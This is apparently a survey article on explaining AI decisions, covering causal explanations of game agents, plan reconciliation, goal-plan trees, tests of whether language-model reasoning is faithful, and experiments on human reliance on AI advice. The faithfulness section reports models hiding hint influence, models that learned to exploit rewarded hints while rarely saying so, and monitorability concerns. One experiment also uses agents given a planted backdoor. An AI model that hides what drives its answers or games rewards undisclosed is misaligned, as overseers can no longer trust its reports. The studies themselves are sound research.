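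Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem with their own version of Amidar, which let them alter one element of the game at a time. In one test, they filled in one line segment before play began. This put the agent slightly closer to completing the level, yet the agent earned roughly a tenth of its usual reward. They had not picked the change to trick the network, the way researchers search for pixel patterns that fool an image classifier.

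Witty and colleagues sort game positions into three groups: those an agent reaches in its usual play, those it could reach but normally doesn't, and valid positions that no sequence of moves from the usual start would produce, such as the board with one segment filled in. An agent can do well on the first group from memory alone, and a test in the environment where it trained covers only that group.

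Removing a single enemy also made the agent play worse on average, and removing more made it play even worse. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) inferred that the agent was using the enemies as a signal for what to do next. This is plausible because Amidar's enemies move along a fixed track at a constant speed, so their positions could serve as a clock.

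The agent had therefore memorised good moves for familiar positions without learning a general rule, such as "avoid enemies", that an explanation could report. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what the character would do in an unscripted scene. An action influence model of Amidar would still have produced a reason for every move, since turning west does lead to unvisited segments and more points. That reason would have been sound as an explanation of the plan, but it would have left the user expecting the agent to cope with a slightly different board.

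Other training methods reduced the problem but did not remove it. The team trained agents on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game that generates many levels, and tested them on new ones. An agent trained by PPO, a method that adjusts the choice of actions directly, handled 90 per cent of the new variants, while one trained by deep Q-learning handled 80 per cent. Varied training seems to make an agent more likely to have a rule that an explanation could describe.

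For Amidar, Druce, Harradon and Tittle tried to show users how far to trust the agent instead of explaining single moves. Their display plots two measures during play. The first is the gap between the reward the agent predicted and the reward it then earned. The second is the distance between the current position and the most similar one in training, measured inside the agent's network. The display also shows what would happen if someone added a line segment, filled one in or moved the player. It marks each altered game green if the agent would earn more than 75 per cent of its normal average and red if it would earn less. The officer using the convoy aid after a flood needs similar information about whether today's conditions resemble those in which the aid has worked. However, the first measure requires playing the game to the end, so it is not available when the user has to decide.

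### CAMEL and the choice among counterfactuals

The team then moved to a small StarCraft II scenario in which marines defend a base, and built CAMEL (Causal Model to Explain Learning), which models the agent's choices rather than the game. According to XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the developers' description of the software, they first define variables that a person can understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen, and write code to compute them from the raw game data. They collect these variables and the agent's actions over several hundred games and fit a causal model that links the two. To explain a move, the software looks for changes in the variables that would have led to a different action. For example, it might report that the agent would have gone to square A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top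 half.

The explanations use readable variables because a network's actual inputs are too low-level to explain its behavior usefully. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation would be that the system would have detected someone in brighter clothes, but the system receives pixels, and experiments that alter pixels can mislead people about the effect of clothes.

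CAMEL gives system explanations, using a list of variables that people supply by hand. If the agent responds to something that is not on the list, the model can only attribute the response to listed variables that tend to accompany it. XAITK reports that the model was more than 99 per cent accurate on data held back from training, but this figure measures how well the model predicts the agent's actions in ordinary games. A counterfactual is a claim about a game that did not happen, and the direct test is to set up that game and watch the agent, as the team had done with Amidar.

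Another good way to test explanations is to plant a fault in the agent, because researchers then know the true cause in advance and can check whether the explanation names it. For their last experiment, the team "poisoned" their agents so that an agent would stop attacking under set conditions, for instance when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter and the number of marines was odd. The team used these agents mainly to find out whether people could learn when to switch them off.

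Even a perfect causal model yields far too many true counterfactuals. A large change in one variable or small changes in several may switch the agent's action, and one change can strengthen or cancel another. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old philosophical example in which flowers died because the gardener did not water them. The flowers would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but nobody would explain their death by her failure to do so. People choose the relevant cause easily, using their sense of what is normal and whose job it was to water the flowers. The researchers considered showing users only the top few counterfactuals, but found no clear way to rank them, and they describe the general problem as unsolved.

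The convoy aid would have recommended route B if the bridge were stronger, if the trucks carried less, if the ford were closer or if the depot stayed open after dark. All four statements may be true of the aid. The one about the bridge gives the officer a reason to check a report, and the one about the load suggests splitting the cargo between more trucks. Software that always showed the smallest numerical change might pick the ford's location, which the officer cannot change. A faithful explanation can therefore be useless or draw the officer's attention away from the weakest part of the recommendation.

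### Replacing the hand-drawn graph

Later methods try to reduce what people must supply. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for self-driving cars that needs no fixed causal graph, only a simulator that can run a traffic scene forward with realistic variation. The method simulates many alternative versions of the scene, identifies which factors mattered most to the car's decision, and puts them into words. In the paper's tests, it found the right causes even with many other vehicles around. It relies on the simulator to represent how the other drivers would behave.

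In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learn the graph from recordings of play. They object that action influence models need an expert to draw the graph, and that tying each arrow to one action makes little sense in a game where dozens of units act at once. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simple war game used in research. Experts still name the features, which are counts of each type of unit on each side. For every pair of features, the software fits a statistical model that estimates how much changing the first alters the second while the others stay the same. It draws an arrow only if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates have the same sign. One graph covers all the recorded games, and a smaller one covers the current moment. In one position, arrows ran from the agent's barracks to its archer-like "ranged" units, and from those units to a fall in the number of enemy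 heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed an enemy heavy unit.

An arrow like this can reflect the rules of the game rather than the agent's strategy, since barracks produce ranged units whoever is playing. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the graphs as stand-ins that are faithful to the agent's behaviour but not to its internal reasoning. The graphs thus fall between a system explanation and a plan explanation. Reading the arrows as causal also assumes that the named features include everything relevant. The researchers had to add elapsed time as a feature because the software might otherwise link events that merely tend to happen at the same stage of a game.

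To check fidelity, the researchers predicted the agent's actions from the features that the graph showed as their causes. Accuracy ranged from 86 per cent in a reduced version of MicroRTS to 91 per cent for balancing a pole. An ordinary decision tree scored 80 and 94 per cent on the same two tasks, so the causal graph improved accuracy only in MicroRTS, the more complicated of the two. The test left out every moment when the graph showed no cause for the action and a user would therefore get no explanation.

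In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate explanations using a world model, a network that predicts what a situation will look like after an action. Some agents already have one, which they use to practise without acting in the real environment. The researchers train a second model on the same recordings with the order of events reversed, so that it predicts the situation before an action. When the user names the action they wanted, the forward model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model then generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken it. If someone has moved an object that a robot needs, the picture may show the object in its old place.

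This system explanation needs no graph or named variables. It avoids choosing among counterfactuals by showing a whole scene and leaving the user to spot the difference. Its main limit is that the reverse model is trained only on situations the agent encountered in training, so it is least dependable in unfamiliar situations, where the user most needs an explanation. Singh and colleagues found that people identified the causes of failures more often when they were shown the pictures. A computational check would be to place the agent in the pictured situation and see whether it takes the action.

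### Model reconciliation

Planning software with a written model can show that its plan is the best one according to that model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call that kind of explanation a "soliloquy". In their view, a plan puzzles people mainly because their understanding of the task differs from the planner's model, and the planner should correct that understanding only as far as necessary.

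Let M_R be the planner's model, M_H the user's, and π a plan that is optimal in M_R. Write C(π, M) for the cost of the plan in model M and C*(M) for the cost of the best plan in that model. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes to M_H, each bringing it into line with M_R, that produces a model M′ in which

C(π, M′) = C*(M′).

Once the user accepts the changes, no other plan looks better. To find these changes, the software starts from the user's model and searches for the smallest combination of corrections that makes the plan optimal.

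Their first example is a warehouse-style robot that must tuck its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. An operator who doesn't know this doesn't see why the plan is "pick up the block, tuck, move, put it down". The operator's model differs from the robot's in three ways: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a crouch, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. The first correction alone makes the plan optimal in the operator's model, so the robot reports only that one. The operator then accepts the plan but still doesn't know about crouching.

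In a later paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) apply the method to a robot searching a damaged building for a commander outside, whose map dates from before the disaster. Suppose the map shows a west corridor of 20 metres and an east corridor of 40 metres leading to an injured person. The robot plans to go east. Its own map differs from the commander's in five respects:

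1. The door to the east corridor, locked on the commander's map, is open.
2. Rubble blocks the west corridor near the entrance.
3. The ceiling has come down at the far end of the west corridor.
4. A hole in a wall offers a short way round the rubble near the entrance.
5. Debris fills a storeroom that is on neither route.

| Type of explanation | Differences reported | Result for the commander |
|---|---|---|
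| Plan patch (only what concerns the plan's own actions) | 1 | East is possible, but west still looks shorter |
| Minimally complete | 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | East is the best route |
| Minimally monotonic (the shortest that later corrections cannot overturn) | 1 and 3 | East is the best route, whatever else the commander learns from the robot |
| Full model patch | All five | East is the best route, with irrelevant detail |

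The two minimally complete explanations are both true and the same length, but one is better. If the robot reports the rubble and later mentions the hole in the wall while explaining another plan, the commander will think the west corridor is open after all. Reporting the fallen ceiling avoids this. Counting changes therefore does not solve the selection problem. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* notes that minimal explanations are generally not unique and that users value some more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory.

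Model reconciliation produces plan explanations that are, by definition, faithful to the planner's model. The software accepts a set of changes only if the plan is optimal afterwards, and every change must come from the planner's model. Fidelity therefore needs no prediction test, and the 2017 paper's computational trials measured how efficiently the algorithms find explanations. The procedure doesn't check the planner's model against the building. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for a fallen ceiling, the explanation will pass the mistake on to a commander whose old map was right.

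The method requires someone to write the planner's model beforehand, and the software also needs a copy of the user's model in the same formal language. The 2017 paper assumes that this copy is available and concedes that in practice the software would have to learn it. It also assumes that the user can work out the best plan in the corrected model as well as the planner can. That is reasonable with two corridors, but an officer who has just accepted six corrections to a road network of several hundred junctions can't see that route A is now the shortest and has to rely on the planner for that.

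*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes a method that adds the user's question to the planning problem as a constraint. The method doesn't need a copy of the user's model, because users reveal what they had in mind when they ask the question.

### Goal-plan trees

The remaining method suits belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose programmers write out goals, beliefs and preferences explicitly. A goal-plan tree lays out such a program with the main goal at the top, subgoals below it, and actions with the conditions they need at the bottom. Some subgoals require every branch, while others require a choice of one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent whose goal is to get coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen with its own or a colleague's staff card, decent coffee from Ann's office if Ann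 is in, or good coffee from a shop if it has money.

The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Ann is out, a colleague's card was available, and the agent has money. Asked only why it fetched its own card, the software collects everything in the tree that bore on the action, which comes to six factors:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
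- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When a user asks why the software fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation includes only two factors, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. To select these, the software finds the lowest point in the tree where the two actions diverge, which is the choice of card. It discards everything above that point, because the wish for kitchen coffee and Ann's absence would have been the same with either card. It also drops the conditions for any earlier actions, assuming that someone who asks about this step found the previous ones unsurprising.

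How many factors the explanation leaves out depends on the alternative the user asks about. By the same rules, an explanation of why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop would keep all six factors, because those two actions are on branches that split at the top of the tree. If the user names no alternative, the software finds every action the agent could have started instead and keeps any factor that matters to at least one of them.

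Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid alternative. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive one stopped growing. This comparison measured only length. The explanations are faithful by construction if the agent actually runs on the tree, because they cite the factors the program used to choose.

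The result is a system explanation in terms that also make it a plan explanation. If a belief is false, the explanation can still be correct about the system but wrong about the plan. "Ann was not in her office" correctly reports why the agent ruled out her coffee even if she was there. The drawback is that programmers write everything by hand, including the preferences, and the explanation can include only what they wrote. The agent can report that it prefers its own card, but it cannot add that borrowing a card is a nuisance to colleagues unless someone has recorded that reason. Swartout made the same complaint, on a larger scale, about the expert systems of 1981.

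Shortening an explanation to a contrast can also leave out what the user wants to know if the software guesses the wrong alternative. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The software assumed the alternative was tossing the pancake in the air, so it answered that the robot had a spatula. It left out that the first side was cooked, which is what someone wondering "why now?" would want to know. In another scenario, a search-and-rescue drone agreed to guide a rescuer and then flew towards a charging station. The short answer explained why the drone had not started charging at once (it was not at the station yet) but omitted the low battery. People in Winikoff's experiment preferred the full explanation in both cases. Winikoff advises letting users state the alternative themselves.

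## Whether language-model rationales are faithful

Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent can report its reasons accurately because it runs on a written list of them. A language model has no such list. It writes text in small pieces called tokens, calculating each one from all the text before it, including the user's request and what the model has already written. If a planning aid built on a language model recommends route A and adds that the bridge on B is weak, the same process produced both the recommendation and the reason. How the two are related depends partly on which the model wrote first.

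### Reasons written before and after the answer

Language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones, often in a channel separate from the answer. These steps can shape the answer, because the model calculates the answer from the text before it. If the aid writes "trucks thirty tonnes, bridge limit twenty" before naming a route, those figures become part of the input from which it calculates the route. But the model may not use them, since it also has the original request and may have already chosen a route from that alone.

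Text written after the answer cannot have shaped it. When an officer asks the aid why it chose A, the model writes a new text, with the choice of A already in its input. The reply may still be correct, because the model has the same reports and may weigh them as it did before, but it may also be wrong in a way that nobody would notice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced the internal activity of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the network did something like looking up the rough sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while another part calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, as schools teach it, and did not mention the lookup.

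Language models also draft military courses of action, in programs such as COA-GPT (2024). Park, Shim and Kim write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) that military decisions require accountability and a justification based on doctrine. A written rationale beside each plan would seem to provide these. They also note that few technical details or test results for such systems are public. The evidence on faithfulness therefore comes from general-purpose models, mostly answering multiple-choice questions.

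### The hint test

The most common test adds something to the prompt to influence the model's answer, then checks whether the model's stated reasons mention it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked each model a question with four options, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switched to that option, another language model read its reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged the hint.

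Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions this way. The hint changes 200 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, a rate of 25 per cent. The other 800 questions don't count, because the reasoning need not mention a hint that had no effect. The count of 200 may be slightly too high, since a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes switch to C by chance. If 20 of the switches happened by chance and the reasoning mentioned the hint in none of them, the true rate would be 50 out of 180, or about 28 per cent.

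A tester could add a line to a request to the convoy aid saying that the colonel prefers route A. If the aid then switches its recommendation from B to A and gives a weak bridge on B as the reason, the officer sees a sensible explanation and no sign that the colonel's preference caused the switch.

The test comes from 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for the next question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

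Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied the test to reasoning models in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. According to Young, reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of room does not explain the omissions. When Anthropic trained models with rewards for reaching the hinted answer, they learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

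### Measurements from 2026

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

These figures come from one judge, the model Claude Sonnet 4. Young also used a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods often gave different results.

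| Hint | Acknowledged, single judge (%) | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

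The gap between the phrase search and the judge is widest for the professor. The search counted any reasoning that reported what the professor believed, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on that belief. Much of the reasoning apparently mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. An officer who read "the colonel prefers A, but the bridge on B is too weak" would likewise know that the colonel's preference was in the input, but not whether it had settled the choice.

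DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. The difference is not good evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judges used different criteria, and the company may have updated the model in between. Barez and colleagues report that a third study, by James Chua and Owain Evans, found a rate of 59 per cent for the same model. Chua and Evans also gave their test to DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the training in long reasoning, and found a rate of only 7 per cent, so their study does show an improvement. Reasoning models seem to disclose more than earlier models, but the figure for any one model depends heavily on the hints and the judge.

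For the leading closed models, most of the evidence comes from the companies that build them. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three companies had reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it audits its models, but less in the more powerful ones. By contrast, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Astra is also much better than its predecessors at controlling what its chain of thought contains when instructed to. OpenAI has concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

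Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message, but a planning aid would gather much of its material by searching reports, messages and databases. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters, using 15 open-weight models. They asked the models for views on questions such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence came either in the user's message or from a software tool, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's preference. A judge then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

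All 15 models mentioned the decision to follow the preference in their reasoning less often when the evidence came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Answers that followed the preference without mentioning that decision in the reasoning were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the material came from a tool. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about preferences in the user's message.

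Suppose the convoy aid finds an old email in which the commander complains about slow convoys, and ranks the faster road higher because of it. The officer is less likely to learn this from the aid's reasoning than if someone had typed the complaint into the request. Gema and colleagues tested only preferences, so the result may not hold for factual material such as a bridge report.

The officer may not see the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55 per cent of cases, in both in 32 per cent, in neither in 12 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. The most extreme case was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Such words appeared in its reasoning 93 per cent of the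 time, but in none of its 819 answers.

Young searched for single words, including common ones such as "source" and "evaluation". The reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain one of these words by accident, and the real gap between the two may be smaller than measured. Even so, a rationale printed beside a recommendation is likely to leave out influences that the model's reasoning mentions. Showing users the full reasoning would help, but Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold it, such as preventing competitors from using it to train their own models.

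### Editing and removing the reasoning

Hint tests check whether the reasoning leaves out a known cause of the answer. Other tests check whether the stated steps affect the answer. A researcher deletes a step, inserts a mistake or cuts the reasoning short, then has the model answer from the altered text. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model working out the square root of 144 still answered 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

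If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the step may have played no part in producing the answer, or it may have mattered until it was deleted. A network often has several routes to the same result, such as remembering a fact and calculating it, and when researchers block one, another can take over. A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because edited reasoning can look unlike anything the model would write, and the change may show only that the odd text disrupted the model. Barez and colleagues regard telling these cases apart as an unsolved problem.

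*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study that corrupted individual reasoning steps and measured how much the model's preference for its answer shifted. The effect disappeared about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain. If this holds for planning, the model may have already chosen a route before it writes the closing comparison of routes A and B, the part that looks most like a staff officer's summary.

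Another test rewords the reasoning while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording carried information that a human reader could not see.

Written reasoning is more likely to matter when a task is too hard to do without it. A model might need it to work out arrival times for thirty trucks over several roads, but probably not to pick the shorter of two roads. As models improve, they can do more tasks without it. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

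### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts omissions as falsehoods. A network's calculation involves many influences at once, and any short account must leave some out. Reasoning that omits the professor's opinion may still accurately describe other influences on the answer.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80 per cent of the changed answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. In those cases, they then replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed more than a fifth of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers. They also retrained models to forget single steps. For one of the three models, forgetting some step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where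 this test was possible.

Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can act. It may affect the answer directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint and c_h the reasoning it wrote with it. Write p for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

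direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10 per cent when it has no hint and uses the reasoning it wrote without one. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 30 per cent, so the direct effect is 20 points. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability from 10 to 45 per cent, so the indirect effect is 35 points. With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a detectable indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

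This refutes the claim that such reasoning is always an afterthought, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on that reasoning. If the colonel's preference leads the aid to write a paragraph on the weakness of the bridge, and that paragraph leads it to recommend A, the bridge is one of the causes of the recommendation. But the aid wrote about the bridge because of the colonel's preference, so the officer would wrongly expect it to recommend A whoever was in command.

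Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times, on the theory that a hint left out of one account for lack of space would turn up in another. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent. The figure stayed below 50 per cent for the other two small models, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares. Even the highest figure is consistent with most rationales omitting the hint. A model that mentions the hint in one attempt out of eight would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 88 per cent of the time, but an officer who reads a single rationale would have only a one-in-eight chance of seeing it mentioned.

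Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Their own standard requires an account of every causally important factor, though not of every calculation. A hint that changes the answer is such a factor, so reasoning that omits it does not meet the standard, however much the other steps contributed.

### What a planner can check

An unfaithful rationale can still be a sound plan explanation, because a person can check the plan without knowing how the AI chose it, as with a path drawn through a maze. Suppose the aid gives three reasons for taking route A: the bridge on B bears only twenty tonnes, the depot on A has fuel for thirty trucks, and the enemy has no more than a platoon near A's main crossroads. If the staff confirm all three claims and the enemy is unlikely to move, the officer has good reason to take route A, even if the aid really chose it because of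 the colonel's note.

Barez and colleagues describe a medical version of this. A model reaches the correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification is unfaithful, but it helps the doctor check the diagnosis, though they warn that it may also hide systematic errors. Similarly, an aid that follows the colonel's wishes will give true and sensible reasons as long as the colonel is right, but the officer won't be able to tell from those reasons when the colonel is wrong.

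Checking the claims also does not reveal what the rationale leaves out. An aid already biased towards A can list three true facts in its favour and omit that the road passes within range of enemy artillery. The officer can partly make up for this by asking the aid to argue for B. If the case for B is just as convincing, the case for A was a weak reason to choose A.

A faithful rationale can describe bad reasoning. Suppose the aid writes that the bridge carried heavy trucks last year and will therefore carry them today, and it recommends route B because of this step. The officer should reject the advice, but now knows what to correct, and can give the aid the current bridge report and run it again. If the aid had reached B some other way and only written about last year's trucks, the new report might change the rationale but not the recommendation.

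Staff who suspect a particular influence can run the hint test themselves. A language model's output may vary between runs, so a single comparison proves little. If the aid recommends A in nine runs out of ten with the colonel's note in the request, and in three out of ten without it, the note is very probably affecting the choice, whatever the rationale contains. The test works only for influences that someone has thought to check.

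## Experiments that add an explanation to AI advice

A written explanation can help someone check an AI's recommendation even if it misreports how the AI reached that recommendation. Experiments can show whether people use explanations this way. The usual design gives one group AI advice and another group the same advice with an explanation, then compares how often each group follows the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Comparing explained advice with no advice would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates these effects within a single decision by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages.

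### Explanations and confidence scores

By 2020, several experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these experiments the AI alone did better than people did with its help. In one, people working alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake 51 per cent of the time. With the AI's advice and explanations they reached 75 per cent, but the AI alone scored 87 per cent. People could therefore have improved simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

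Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants had no help, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and, for the logic questions, arguments of one or two sentences that the researchers based on a test preparation book. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

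The AI's advice helped on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, while the AI alone scored 84 per cent. When the AI also highlighted words to explain its answer, people scored 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made no detectable difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

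The book reviews were an exception, because the highlighted words improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI made its mistakes on reviews that most people found easy, so participants noticed them and learned to discount its advice.

People liked the explanations more than the effect on their scores warranted. On the logic questions, one group saw an argument for the AI's answer and, when the AI's confidence was low, an argument for its second choice too. In that group, 63 per cent rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45 per cent of the group that saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

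### When checking is easier than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued that people often have little reason to study an explanation. Checking a written argument about a passage takes roughly as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question, so someone who wants to save effort will accept the AI's answer without checking. They predicted that an explanation would reduce over-reliance if it made checking the answer much easier than doing the task.

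In five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

In the first study, the highlighted path made no detectable difference on small or medium mazes, but on large ones (50 by 50 squares) it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. In the second study, participants read the path as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace on the maze themselves. They followed wrong advice about as often as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never followed wrong advice.

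The fourth study varied the reward instead of the effort. Participants followed wrong advice less often when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This fits a simple rule. Let p be the AI's accuracy, q the person's accuracy after checking, B the value of a correct answer and c the cost of the effort of checking. Checking is better than accepting the advice unread if

(q − p)B > c.

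If checking raised accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent, it would be worth an average of 7.5 cents per maze with a 50-cent reward, but only 0.15 cents with a one-cent reward. Checking also has to be a better use of effort than solving the maze unaided, which is why the highlighted path mattered most on large mazes. An officer choosing a road has much more than 50 cents at stake, but has only five minutes to decide, so time for checking is harder to spare.

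The mazes were a favourable case for explanations because anyone who traced a wrong path would find the wall it crossed. Checking the claims in a written rationale, however, does not reveal what the rationale leaves out.

### Averages across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured the differences between averages in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations had no significant effect on either difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites another meta-analysis that also found a benefit from AI assistance but no additional benefit from explanations.

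Vaccaro and colleagues compared results from different experiments, which may have differed in many ways besides the explanations. Their measure of overall performance would also hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice, like those in the beer reviews. The AI systems in these experiments date from mid-2023 or earlier.

People working with the AI did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate in each. People who scored 55 per cent alone at detecting fake hotel reviews reached 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI alone. People who scored 81 per cent alone at identifying birds reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest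 that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to overrule the AI. If so, catching a bad recommendation depends largely on knowledge that a short explanation may not supply.

### Showing people how past advice turned out

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind those averages. In the typical study, participants worked through 30 cases in one session without practice and never learned which answers were correct. When participants saw explanations but not the correct answers, they did worse with AI help than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they saw both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. In studies without explanations, feedback on the correct answers made no clear difference.

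Explanations may become useful once feedback lets people learn which kinds tend to accompany wrong advice. For example, an officer who hears how each convoy fared might notice that the aid's explanations are least dependable when they mention fords. But the positive estimate comes from only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and none of the 74 papers reported an experiment that varied the feedback. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants who received explanations and feedback outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but so did those who received feedback and a confidence score without an explanation.

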